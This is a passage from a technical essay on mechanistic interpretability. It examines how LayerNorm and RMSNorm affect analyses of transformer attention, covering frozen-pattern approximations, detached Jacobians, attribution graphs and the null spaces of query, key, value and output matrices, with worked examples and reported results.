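At the smallest distance, rotation did 42.9 times as much damage as rescaling (before rounding). The Jacobian predicts this for the next block, because a change along the vector itself doesn't affect the block's output. Rescaling still has some effect because the stream bypasses the block. If an edit turns $x$ into $\alpha x$, the block computes the same output $h$ as before, but the stream then holds $\alpha x + h$ instead of $x + h$, so the old content gains or loses weight relative to everything that later blocks add.

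For grammar, by contrast, rescaling did more damage than rotation. The model originally preferred the sentence with correct subject-verb agreement in 89.5% of 200 pairs. At distance 5, rotation reduced this to 87.9% and rescaling to 69.1%. Vardhan and Teja suggest that a vector's length carries information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. But the correlation they found was only 0.142, which accounts for 2% of the variance, so this seems a weak explanation for such a large drop.

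They also tried to trace the damage by restoring parts of the undisturbed computation. Restoring the attention outputs recovered 28.4% of the loss from rotation and 15.2% of the loss from rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs recovered 13.7% of the loss from rotation and 29.9% of the loss from rescaling, so most of the damage in both cases came through neither set of outputs.

The loss result was stronger in Pythia-1.4B, where rotation did 56.8 times as much damage as rescaling at distance 2. It also held in OPT-1.3B, although restoring attention helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains this reversal. But RMSNorm ignores the length of its input just as LayerNorm does, so the geometry doesn't explain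 it, and TinyLlama differs from Pythia in other ways. Normalisation only stops the next block from using length directly, so the importance of length to the whole network has to be measured separately for each model.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

Removing the division also tests how much it matters. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2 small with a constant equal to its average over a few texts. Each LayerNorm then becomes an affine map, so a coordinate that a head doesn't read can no longer affect that head through the scale.

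Replacing all the layer normalisations at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with some fine-tuning after each, worked. The replacements started with those before the MLPs, then those on the path to queries and keys, then those on the path to values, and ended with the one before the unembedding. The first token and the end-of-text token needed their own constant until near the end, because their vectors have much larger standard deviations. The process used about 500 million tokens and took roughly two hours on one GPU.

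On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the resulting model had a loss of 3.000, against 2.966 for a model with the same fine-tuning and its LayerNorm intact. On the Pile, another text collection, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. That drop in performance would be too large for a commercial model, but it is small for a change that removes every division by a normalisation scale.

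Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that encourages vectors at different positions to have similar standard deviations. This pushes the model towards the near-constant lengths that would also keep subspaces separate under pre-norm. The table gives the increase in loss over the best version that keeps LayerNorm:

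| Model | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The filter excludes texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, which affects the results for the largest model. On the full Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. A handful of unusual texts caused almost all of the difference in means. So normalisation may matter little on ordinary text but still prevent extreme errors on rare inputs. The models without it were also overconfident, and neurons that act through the normalisation scale no longer had any effect.

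Two later studies removed normalisation from other designs:

- Kanavalau and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories and gradually turned the RMSNorm inside each block into a fixed linear map. Loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final normalisation as well required an extra penalty to stop the logits from growing.
- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalisations in a model the size of GPT-2 small that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give positions a weight of exactly zero. Loss rose by 0.0087 in a single run, which included further training.

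These models are all small by current standards, and Baroni and colleagues left more recent ones to future work. The results also show only that a network of this kind can adapt to working without the division. Replacing every LayerNorm at once failed, which shows that the original GPT-2 still relies on it.

Measurements on the logits lead to the same conclusion. Researchers usually split a logit into one contribution per component while keeping the normalisation scale from the original run. Baroni and colleagues compared each head's contribution with its true effect, which is the change in the logit after subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recomputing the scale. In the original GPT-2 small, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect. With LayerNorm removed, the two agree exactly because the last step is affine.

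They also expected removing LayerNorm to improve the first-order estimates of attribution patching. These estimates were known to be poor on the residual stream, and many researchers blamed LayerNorm because its derivative vanishes along the stream vector. They compared the estimates with true patching on 480 prompts in which the model had to work out which of two people received something. The errors were about the same with and without LayerNorm, so the other nonlinearities, softmax and the MLPs, were apparently enough to cause them.

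## Treating attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants

Removing LayerNorm from a model takes further training and produces a slightly different model. To study the original model, researchers often run it on one prompt, record the attention patterns and normalisation scales, and treat them as constants. This frozen approximation makes every attention layer linear, and several interpretability methods depend on it.

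### What freezing keeps and what it drops

Let stars mark the recorded values. With RMSNorm, the output of a frozen head is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{a_{ij}^*}{r_j^*}\; W_{OV}\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, x_j$$

Everything in front of $x_j$ is now a fixed matrix, so the output is exactly linear in the residual stream. Doubling every vector in the stream doubles the output, and the combined effect of two edits is the sum of their separate effects. The same is true of LayerNorm, apart from a constant that comes from its bias. A stack of frozen attention layers is linear too, because residual connections only add. Freezing doesn't make MLPs linear, so each method has to handle them another way.

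To see what freezing leaves out, suppose an edit changes each attention weight $a_j$ by $\delta a_j$ and each value $v_j$ by $\delta v_j$. Multiplying out $(a_j + \delta a_j)(v_j + \delta v_j)$ splits the change in the head's output, before $W_O$, into three terms:

$$\underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, \delta v_j}_{\text{value term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \delta a_j\, v_j}_{\text{pattern term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \delta a_j\, \delta v_j}_{\text{joint term}}$$

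The value term is the effect of the new values under the old pattern, and it is the only one that survives when we freeze the pattern. Freezing the scale then removes part of the value term as well. Leaving out the gain, an edit $\delta x_j$ changes the value by

$$\delta v_j = \frac{W_V\, \delta x_j}{r_j} + \Big(\frac{1}{r_j'} - \frac{1}{r_j}\Big) W_V (x_j + \delta x_j)$$

where $r_j'$ is the scale after the edit. The frozen approximation keeps only $W_V\, \delta x_j / r_j$.

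The four-dimensional example shows the consequences. The head takes its key from the first coordinate and its value from the second, and at $q = 1$ it outputs 0.762. The value terms in this table use the true scale:

| Edit | Value term | Pattern term | Joint term | True change | Frozen prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $(0,2,0,0)$ to $B$ | 0.238 | 0 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Add $(2,0,0,0)$ to $B$ | 0 | −0.762 | 0 | −0.762 | 0 |
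| Add $(2,2,0,0)$ to $B$ | 0.238 | −0.762 | 0.762 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Raise $q$ from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Add 2.606 to coordinate 3 of $A$ | −0.440 | −0.126 | 0.032 | −0.535 | 0 |

The frozen prediction is exact when an edit changes only what the head copies. It misses any edit that acts through the query or the key, or only through the length of a token's vector.

Adding $(2,2,0,0)$ turns $B$ into $A$, and the frozen prediction is exact here too, but only by coincidence. The attention on this position rises from 0.119 to 0.5, but the pattern and joint terms cancel because both tokens now have the same value. Adding half as much, $(1,1,0,0)$, turns $B$ into $(0,0,1,1)$ and lowers the output by 0.031, but the frozen prediction is a rise of 0.119.

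### The frozen map and the Jacobian

The frozen map and the Jacobian are both matrices that depend on the input, and the literature sometimes calls both of them "local" linear approximations. They approximate different things. If $M$ is the frozen map of a function $f$ at the input $x^*$, and $J$ is the Jacobian there, then (leaving out biases)

$$M x^* = f(x^*), \qquad f(x^* + \delta) \approx f(x^*) + J\delta \;\text{ for small } \delta$$

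So $M$ reproduces the output and $J$ predicts how the output changes, and in general neither can replace the other. For RMSNorm without gain, the frozen map is $I/r$, while the Jacobian also removes the component along $x^*$. At $A = (1,1,1,1)$, applying the frozen map to $A$ gives $A$, which is the correct output, but applying the Jacobian to $A$ gives the zero vector.

The two agree on $x^*$ when $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $J x^* = f(x^*)$. A network made only of matrices and ReLUs, with no biases, has this property. RMSNorm doesn't, because it returns the same output for $x$ and $2x$.

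### Reconstructing a whole model on one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extended freezing to entire models, including their MLPs. His method uses the fact that many operations in current models have the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. He freezes $A(x)$ by "detaching" it, which tells the software that computes derivatives to treat a quantity as a constant. Detaching doesn't affect the forward pass, so the model's output stays the same. There are three places to detach:

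- In RMSNorm, he detaches the scale and leaves the numerator alone.
- In attention, he detaches the pattern that softmax produces and leaves the values alone.
- In the MLP, he detaches the nonlinear factor of the activation function. For example, Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, and he treats the sigmoid as a constant.

The Jacobian of the resulting computation is the "detached Jacobian" $J^+$. Despite its name, it is a frozen map. It has one matrix for each input token, and multiplying these by the token embeddings and adding up the results gives the model's final vector:

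$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

The linear layers must have no biases, as in many open models. For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the output) was below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. Computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

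The small error confirms that the code detached the right quantities, but it isn't evidence that the model is nearly linear. The algebra guarantees an exact result, so any remaining error comes from rounding. An earlier version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* gave an error of around $10^{-6}$, which is roughly what one would expect from single-precision arithmetic. In fact, for any function $f$ and any nonzero input $x^*$, the matrix

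$$\frac{f(x^*)\, {x^*}^\top}{\lVert x^* \rVert^2}$$

maps $x^*$ to $f(x^*)$ exactly. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because he builds them from the network's own weights, but their accuracy on $x^*$ is not what makes them so.

A frozen map that is exact at one input can be wrong at nearby inputs. For example, Swish with $\beta = 1$ has the value $-0.2384$ at $x = -2$. The frozen factor there is $\text{sigmoid}(-2) = 0.119$, so under the frozen map, raising $x$ to $-1.9$ raises the output by 0.012. The output actually falls by 0.0088, close to the fall of 0.0091 predicted by the ordinary derivative.

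Golden says the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where he computed it and would be extremely different a short distance away. He thinks this matters less for language models than elsewhere, because real inputs are always token embeddings and never the points in between. That is a fair reply if the goal is to describe how the model handled one prompt, but most claims in interpretability are about what would happen if something changed. Replacing a word is a large jump in the input, and a steering vector usually moves the residual stream to a point that no token embedding occupies.

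He also reports that the matrices are close to rank one. Across 100 short phrases, their stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) averaged 1.06 for the first token in a Llama model and 1.01 in a Qwen model. Each phrase has its own matrices, and their leading directions can differ, so the model as a whole need not compute in only one or two dimensions.

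In a pilot experiment, Golden took the detached Jacobian of a middle layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of other prompts, and mixed the result into that layer. The models then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. He regards this as evidence that detached Jacobians capture meaning. If they are also close to rank one, though, they turn almost any input into a multiple of the same vector, so the experiment may differ little from ordinary steering.

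### Attribution graphs

The best-developed use of freezing is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They handle the MLPs by training a replacement for them, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Only about a hundred features are active at each token. For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales and add back, as a constant, whatever the transcoder got wrong. The input to each feature's activation function is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

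$$\text{input to feature } t = \sum_s z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all linear routes from $s$ to $t$ through residual connections and OV matrices. Token embeddings and the transcoder's errors contribute in the same way. Each product $z_s w_{s \to t}$ is one edge of the graph. Of the three terms in the split, the edges through attention contain only the value terms, with frozen scales. The graph therefore shows what information the heads moved, but not why they attended to those positions.

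Ameisen and colleagues checked the method in several ways, which test different things:

- **Running the transcoder in place of the MLPs.** With attention recomputed as usual and no error correction, the largest version for the 18-layer model agreed with the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The prompts were ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This measures the quality of the transcoder and doesn't involve freezing.
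- **Matching the original on the graph's own prompt.** With freezing and error correction, all activations and outputs match exactly. As with Golden's reconstruction, this is true by construction.
- **Editing features in the original model.** They typically flipped the sign of a group of features and compared the effects with the graph. They describe the results across prompts as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations.

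In one of these edits, Haiku was adding 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit one would get by adding 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from adding 6 and 6, but it gave 91.

These edits are interventions on the original model and the strongest evidence for the graphs. But Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns at their original values during each edit, and they say the results therefore don't account for changes in the patterns. The edits can reveal errors in the transcoder but not errors from freezing attention, because attention is also frozen in the model being tested.

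When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where heads attended, which the graph leaves out because it treats attention patterns as constants.

They compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. For attention, this comparison overstates the frozen model's accuracy, because the frozen model can have the wrong slope even at the point where it was frozen. A first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at its own point. In the example, when we start to move $B$ towards $A$, the frozen prediction rises and the true output falls, however small the step.

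### Tracing where the scores come from

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) return to the information that the original graphs left out. They write that its absence makes the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that token.

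They split each score into one term per pair of features, as in the earlier formula for attention scores. Sparse autoencoders supply the features, and a bias and an unexplained remainder make up the rest of each vector. If the vectors are normalised first, they apply a linearised version of the normalisation to each feature. The terms add up to the score only if this version is the frozen map, because the Jacobian of RMSNorm maps the vector being normalised to zero.

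They also measure how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. If a source feature has direction $g_s$ and activation $z_s$, and a target feature in the next layer has direction $g_t$ and activation $z_t$, one head's contribution is

$$z_s\, z_t\; \big(g_t^\top W_{OV}\, g_s\big)\; a_{ts}$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. The two features have to be in adjacent layers, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To arrange this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with an autoencoder at every layer. The price is that influences through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

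In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads searched both for any name and for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads, changing nothing else about that token. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

This experiment also gives a rough idea of how much frozen patterns can hide. When the patterns of all the unedited heads were frozen, fewer than half as many heads had to be edited to produce the same effect. The paper's suggested explanation is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it instead. An experiment with frozen patterns would miss this compensation and make the edited heads look more important than they are.

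In another case, the value term misses the main difference between two prompts. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, the features that decide the answer received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana". The main difference was which heads carried that input, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The frozen approximation predicts that editing a query has no effect through the head that reads it.

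Explaining the scores doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, since a position may get the most attention because its own score is high or because the others are low. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for every position, but so far they find the important inhibiting terms by inspection. All their interventions are on single prompts, and they don't report how often the explanations are right overall.

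### Sharing out the output without freezing everything

Freezing also prevents double counting when measuring how much each input contributes to the output. A natural measure is the input multiplied by the gradient with respect to it, but in an attention head these contributions add up to more than the output. At $q = 1$ in the example, the values contribute $0.881$ and $-0.119$, which sum to the whole output of $0.762$, and the query contributes another $1 \times 0.420$. The excess arises because attention multiplies weights by values, and the gradient gives each factor full credit for the product. Freezing the pattern removes the excess by giving all the credit to the values. The query then gets none, even though the output would have been 0 with $q = 0$.

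Layer-wise relevance propagation methods pass the model's output backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each operation by fixed rules that keep the total the same. A rule for a product could give everything to one factor, as freezing the other factor does, or half to each. AttnLRP (2024) provides rules for attention and matrix products. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, object that such methods need new rules whenever the model's operations change. Conserving the total is also a weak requirement, because many ways of dividing the output satisfy it and can assign different importance to the same inputs.

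Suzuki and colleagues use integrated gradients, which need no frozen quantities or special rules. The method moves the input in a straight line from a reference point to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance moved. The contributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends. The method also works when the output saturates. If $q$ goes from $-4$ to $4$, the slope is 0.0013 at either end but averages 0.25 along the line, and $8 \times 0.25$ gives the correct change of 2.00.

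They apply this separately to the attention and MLP blocks of BERT-base, an older 12-layer language model, and combine the results to get each token's share of a layer's output. They then compare these shares with the ones they get by treating the layer as a single function. Over 1,700 sentences, the smallest average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214. Moving about 15% of the total from one token to another would produce this distance.

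That figure depends heavily on the reference point. Suzuki and colleagues got it by starting every token at the vector of the token whose output they were explaining, which makes that token's contribution to itself zero by definition. With zero vectors as the reference, the smallest distance was 0.769. When they kept the token's own vector as the reference but added an estimate of its missing contribution to itself, the distance was 0.784. They warn against comparing distances across references, so these figures don't show which reference is best. The distances also measure only whether two calculations agree, and neither calculation tests what happens when a token's information is removed. The straight line can also pass through activations unlike any the model normally produces.

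### Reading features from weights alone

Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) try to learn what features do from the weights, without running any text through the model. They multiply a sparse autoencoder's feature directions by the next layer's query and key matrices to score how strongly each feature, as a query, would attend to every other feature, as a key.

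This setting has no recorded scale to freeze, because the scale depends on everything else in the stream. Their derivation leaves normalisation out, and in the experiments they normalise each feature's direction by itself. They compared scores with and without this normalisation across 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B. The feature rankings agreed closely, with average rank correlations of 0.902 to 0.985 for queries and 0.876 to 0.980 for keys.

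This comparison is between two approximations, neither of which uses the scale the model would apply in context. Liu and Deng acknowledge that measuring against the real scale would require running the model on text. That scale is the same for every feature at one position, so leaving it out doesn't change which feature contributes most there. But the scale differs between positions, so it can still cause the switches in attention described earlier as circuit collapse.

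Their ablation tests are more convincing because they used the full model. They picked out features that, according to the weights, should direct nearly all of a head's attention to a few other features. Then they removed each one from a prompt where it was highly active and measured how much that head's pattern changed. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length. Removing the predicted feature changed the pattern more in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, and the change was typically at least 43 times as large. For features that should attract attention from later positions, the range was 88% to 98%, and the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large.

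So they found features that steer attention despite ignoring normalisation. However, the test only checks whether one effect is larger than another, not whether either matches the size predicted from the weights. It also uses prompts that activate the features unusually strongly.

### Testing a frozen model

Anyone who relies on a frozen model can test it by making the same edit in the original model with nothing frozen, and repeating this for edits of several sizes. Here are the results for moving $B$ towards $A$ in the example, with $q = 1$:

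| Fraction of the way to $A$ | True change in output | Frozen prediction | Jacobian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.005 | 0.012 | −0.005 |
| 0.25 | −0.028 | 0.060 | −0.023 |
| 0.5 | −0.031 | 0.119 | −0.045 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.179 | −0.068 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.238 | −0.091 |

(The Jacobian here includes normalisation, whereas the earlier prediction of −0.18 for the full edit held the scale at 1.) If we tested only the complete swap, we would conclude that the frozen model is perfect and the Jacobian useless, and testing only tiny edits would lead us to the opposite conclusion.

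The size of the error matters as much as the correlation between predicted and true effects, because a prediction can correlate well with the truth and still be several times too large. A simple measure is the length of the error divided by the length of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. The frozen prediction scores 4.9 halfway to $A$.

The omitted terms are also easy to compute. Running the model once without the edit and once with it gives the old and new patterns and values for every head, and the value, pattern and joint terms follow by multiplication. The pattern and joint terms are best reported separately, because at the end of the swap they are $-0.762$ and $0.762$, which sum to zero even though the attention moved.

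To find out which frozen quantity causes an error, one can repeat the edit with only the patterns frozen and with only the scales frozen. For the edit that adds 2.606 to the third coordinate of $A$, these are the changes in output:

| Frozen quantities | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Patterns and scales | 0 |
| Patterns only | −0.440 |
| Scales only | 0 |
| Neither | −0.535 |

Freezing the patterns affects the result here, even though unfreezing them alone makes no difference. When the scale is also unfrozen, it changes the key, and the resulting change in the pattern accounts for the last 0.095 of the fall.

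## Exact null spaces of the query, key, value and output matrices

The frozen approximation describes one input at a time. The null spaces of a head's matrices depend only on the weights, so they could support claims about every input, such as "this head cannot use that direction". These claims are exact for the normalised vectors that the matrices multiply, but normalisation makes some of them approximate and others false for the residual stream.

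### What a head cannot use and what it cannot write

A head reads the normalised vector $\hat{x}$ with three matrices, and each has its own null space:

- Adding a vector from the null space of $W_Q$ at the query position doesn't change the query, so the head attends to the same places.
- Adding a vector from the null space of $W_K$ at a source position doesn't change its key, so the head attends to it as much as before.
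- Adding a vector from the null space of $W_V$ at a source position doesn't change what the head copies from it.

In the four-dimensional example, $W_K = (1\;\;0\;\;0\;\;0)$ maps every vector $(0, a, b, c)$ to zero, and $W_V = (0\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0)$ maps every vector $(a, 0, b, c)$ to zero. The vector $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ can't attract attention, but the head still copies it if it attends to that position for another reason. Only vectors of the form $(0, 0, a, b)$ are in both null spaces and so contribute nothing to either the key or the value.

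The output matrix $W_O$ takes the head's $d_h$ internal numbers as input, so its null space consists of vectors in the head's internal space, and normally contains only the zero vector. Interpretability researchers more often want to know which directions of the stream the head can't write to. These are the vectors perpendicular to every column of $W_O$, which form the null space of $W_O^\top$. In the example, $W_O$ is a single column, so the head can write only multiples of it.

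Multiplying the matrices together usually doesn't enlarge these null spaces. If $W_Q$ has rank $d_h$, every nonzero key gets a nonzero score from some query, so $W_{QK}$ and $W_K$ map the same source-position vectors to zero. Similarly, $W_{OV}$ and $W_V$ have the same null space if $W_O$ has rank $d_h$. For a transformer without normalisation, Menary and colleagues conclude that the left and right null spaces of $W_{QK}$ contain all the information that doesn't affect the head's attention.

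### Counting dimensions

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers of 12 heads, each of dimension 64. A matrix with 64 rows has rank at most 64, so each query, key or value matrix ignores at least $768 - 64 = 704$ dimensions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, computed the ranks for all 144 heads. Every query, key, value and output matrix had rank 64, although a few singular values were close to zero, so the count of 704 is exact for each matrix. A head's query, key and value matrices have 192 rows in total, so the head cannot read from at least 576 dimensions through any of them.

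Many newer models share keys and values between heads. The published configuration of Qwen2-0.5B gives a stream of 896 dimensions and, in each layer, 14 query heads but only 2 key heads and 2 value heads, all of dimension 64. Its MLP has 4,864 neurons. The table shows how many dimensions each matrix, or set of matrices in one layer, must ignore:

| Matrices | GPT-2 small | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
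| One query, key or value matrix | 704 of 768 | 832 of 896 |
| All query matrices | 0 | 0 |
| All key matrices | 0 | 768 |
| All value matrices | 0 | 768 |
| All key and value matrices | 0 | 640 |
| MLP input matrices | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that the matrices have enough rows to read every dimension, but they may still miss some. GPT-2 small's 12 query matrices have 768 rows in total, which is exactly enough, so if two heads read the same direction, the queries together miss another. The MLP has more rows than it needs, with 3,072 in GPT-2 small.

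In Qwen2-0.5B, at least 640 of the 896 dimensions of a token's normalised vector can't affect what other positions receive from that token in a given layer. The queries and the MLP at that position can still read these dimensions, and the MLP can move the information to directions that a later layer's keys or values read. In GPT-2 small, the matrix dimensions don't guarantee any such null space for a whole layer.

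The null space of a head's query matrix $W_Q$ rarely contains any nonzero output of an earlier head, even though it covers 704 of the 768 dimensions. The earlier head writes within a 64-dimensional subspace, and subspaces of 64 and 704 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space usually meet only at zero. The product of the later head's $W_Q$ and the earlier head's $W_O$ is a $64 \times 64$ matrix that shows which outputs the later head's query matrix maps to zero. If the product is nonsingular, no nonzero output is mapped to zero.

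### How much the heads' subspaces overlap

Since exact separation is so rare, Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the degree of overlap. They compare the 64-dimensional subspace that one matrix reads or writes with another's, using principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The projection kernel adds up their squared cosines:

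$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The overlap score of two 64-dimensional subspaces is 64 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If an earlier head's output subspace and a later head's query subspace score 0, everything the earlier head writes lies in the null space of the later head's $W_Q$. Two random subspaces would score about $64^2/768 = 5.33$, so on average a twelfth of an output's squared length would lie in the subspace the later matrix reads.

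GPT-2 small's heads overlap more than that. Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average overlap of 7.71 when they compared queries with queries, keys with keys, values with values and outputs with outputs. The most strongly overlapping pairs included heads that earlier research had found to work together in completing sentences about one person giving something to another. For example, a head in the ninth layer that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name writes into the subspace that name-copying heads in the next two layers use to form their queries.

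The projection kernel was also better at identifying the heads that take part in this task than the older composition score of Elhage and colleagues, which divides the size of the product of two heads' matrices by the sizes of the matrices. The kernel's average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.395, compared with 0.265 for the composition score. For outputs and values, however, three of the four other measures in the comparison did better than the kernel. The researchers also used it to find a head in the fifth layer that attends almost entirely to its own position and whose subspaces overlap strongly with those of many earlier and later heads.

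All three models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters. The method ignores MLPs and mostly ignores normalisation. A large overlap shows that one head could read another's output, but not that it does so on a particular input.

### Folding in the gain and the centring

Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the head's matrix reads the vector. The null space of $W$ alone is therefore a set of directions in the normalised vector after the gain, not in the residual stream. To correct this, one can move every linear part of the normalisation into the matrix. For LayerNorm,

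$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + b = \big[W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\big]\,\frac{x}{\sigma} + (W\beta + b), \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $C$ subtracts the mean. For RMSNorm, the folded matrix is just $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$.

Folding the gain into a matrix can change its null space without changing the null space's dimension. Suppose a head reads the sum of the first two coordinates, so $W = (1\;\;1\;\;0\;\;0)$, and the gain is $(1, 2, 1, 1)$. The folded matrix is $(1\;\;2\;\;0\;\;0)$. The vector $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ is in the null space of $W$, but the folded matrix maps it to $-1$. The folded matrix's null space contains $(2, -1, 0, 0)$ instead. If a coordinate's gain is zero, its basis vector is in the null space of every folded matrix that reads through the same normalisation.

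A library may have already folded the weights it loads, which is worth checking. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that TransformerLens, which many interpretability researchers use, folded weights by default in the version used for their paper but no longer does. Folding can greatly change measures that depend on the size of the weights. After folding and centring, 57 of the 60 strongest connections between heads stayed the same when measured by the projection kernel, compared with 16 of 60 for the composition score.

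Adding any multiple of the all-ones direction $\mathbf{1}$ to LayerNorm's input leaves its output unchanged, because the matrix $C$ maps $\mathbf{1}$ to zero and adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the standard deviation. In GPT-2 small, $\mathbf{1}$ therefore belongs to the folded null space of every query, key, value and MLP input matrix, and the zeros in the GPT-2 column of the table become ones. Nothing a block writes along $\mathbf{1}$ affects later computation, so removing that component from $W_O$ doesn't change the model's output.

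RMSNorm treats the all-ones direction like any other. In the example, $A = (1,1,1,1)$ is the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$, and the head computes a key of 1 and a value of 1 from it.

### Biases and rotary position encoding

Biases don't affect which *changes* a matrix ignores, but they do affect what a head can do with a vector that lies entirely in a null space. With biases on the query and key, the score (before scaling) is

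$$(W_Q \hat{x}_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K \hat{x}_j + b_K) = \hat{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j + b_Q^\top W_K\, \hat{x}_j + \text{terms that are the same for every } j$$

Softmax cancels the terms that are the same for every source position. The term with $b_Q$ remains, so a head can attend more to some tokens than to others even when $W_Q$ maps the vector at the query position to zero. In that case, the example's head would still output $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ if it had a query bias of 1. Menary and colleagues point out that a constant direction in the stream can have the same effect as a query bias. Because the attention weights sum to one, a value bias adds the constant $W_O b_V$ whatever the attention pattern, so it can be included in the output bias.

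Under rotary position encoding, the QK matrix for two tokens at distance $\tau$ is $W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$, where $R(\tau)$ is a rotation. This matrix still maps any vector in the null space of $W_K$ to zero at every distance, because rotating zero gives zero. If $W_Q$ has rank $d_h$, the matrix has the same null space as $W_K$ at every distance.

A query matrix of lower rank makes the null space depend on distance. Suppose $d_h = 2$ and every query has the form $(q, 0)$. A key of $(0, 1)$ then scores zero at distance zero. At a distance where the rotation is 90 degrees, the key becomes $(-1, 0)$ or $(1, 0)$, depending on the direction of rotation, and scores $-q$ or $q$ before scaling. The null space for the whole head therefore contains only vectors that score zero at every distance that can occur. Rotation also makes key biases matter, because the term $(W_Q\hat{x}_i)^\top R(\tau)\, b_K$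 varies with the source token's position, so softmax no longer cancels it.

### Equivalent weights with different singular values

As noted earlier, replacing $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top} W_K$ has no effect on the scores in a head without rotary encoding:

$$(\Lambda W_Q)^\top (\Lambda^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top \Lambda^\top \Lambda^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

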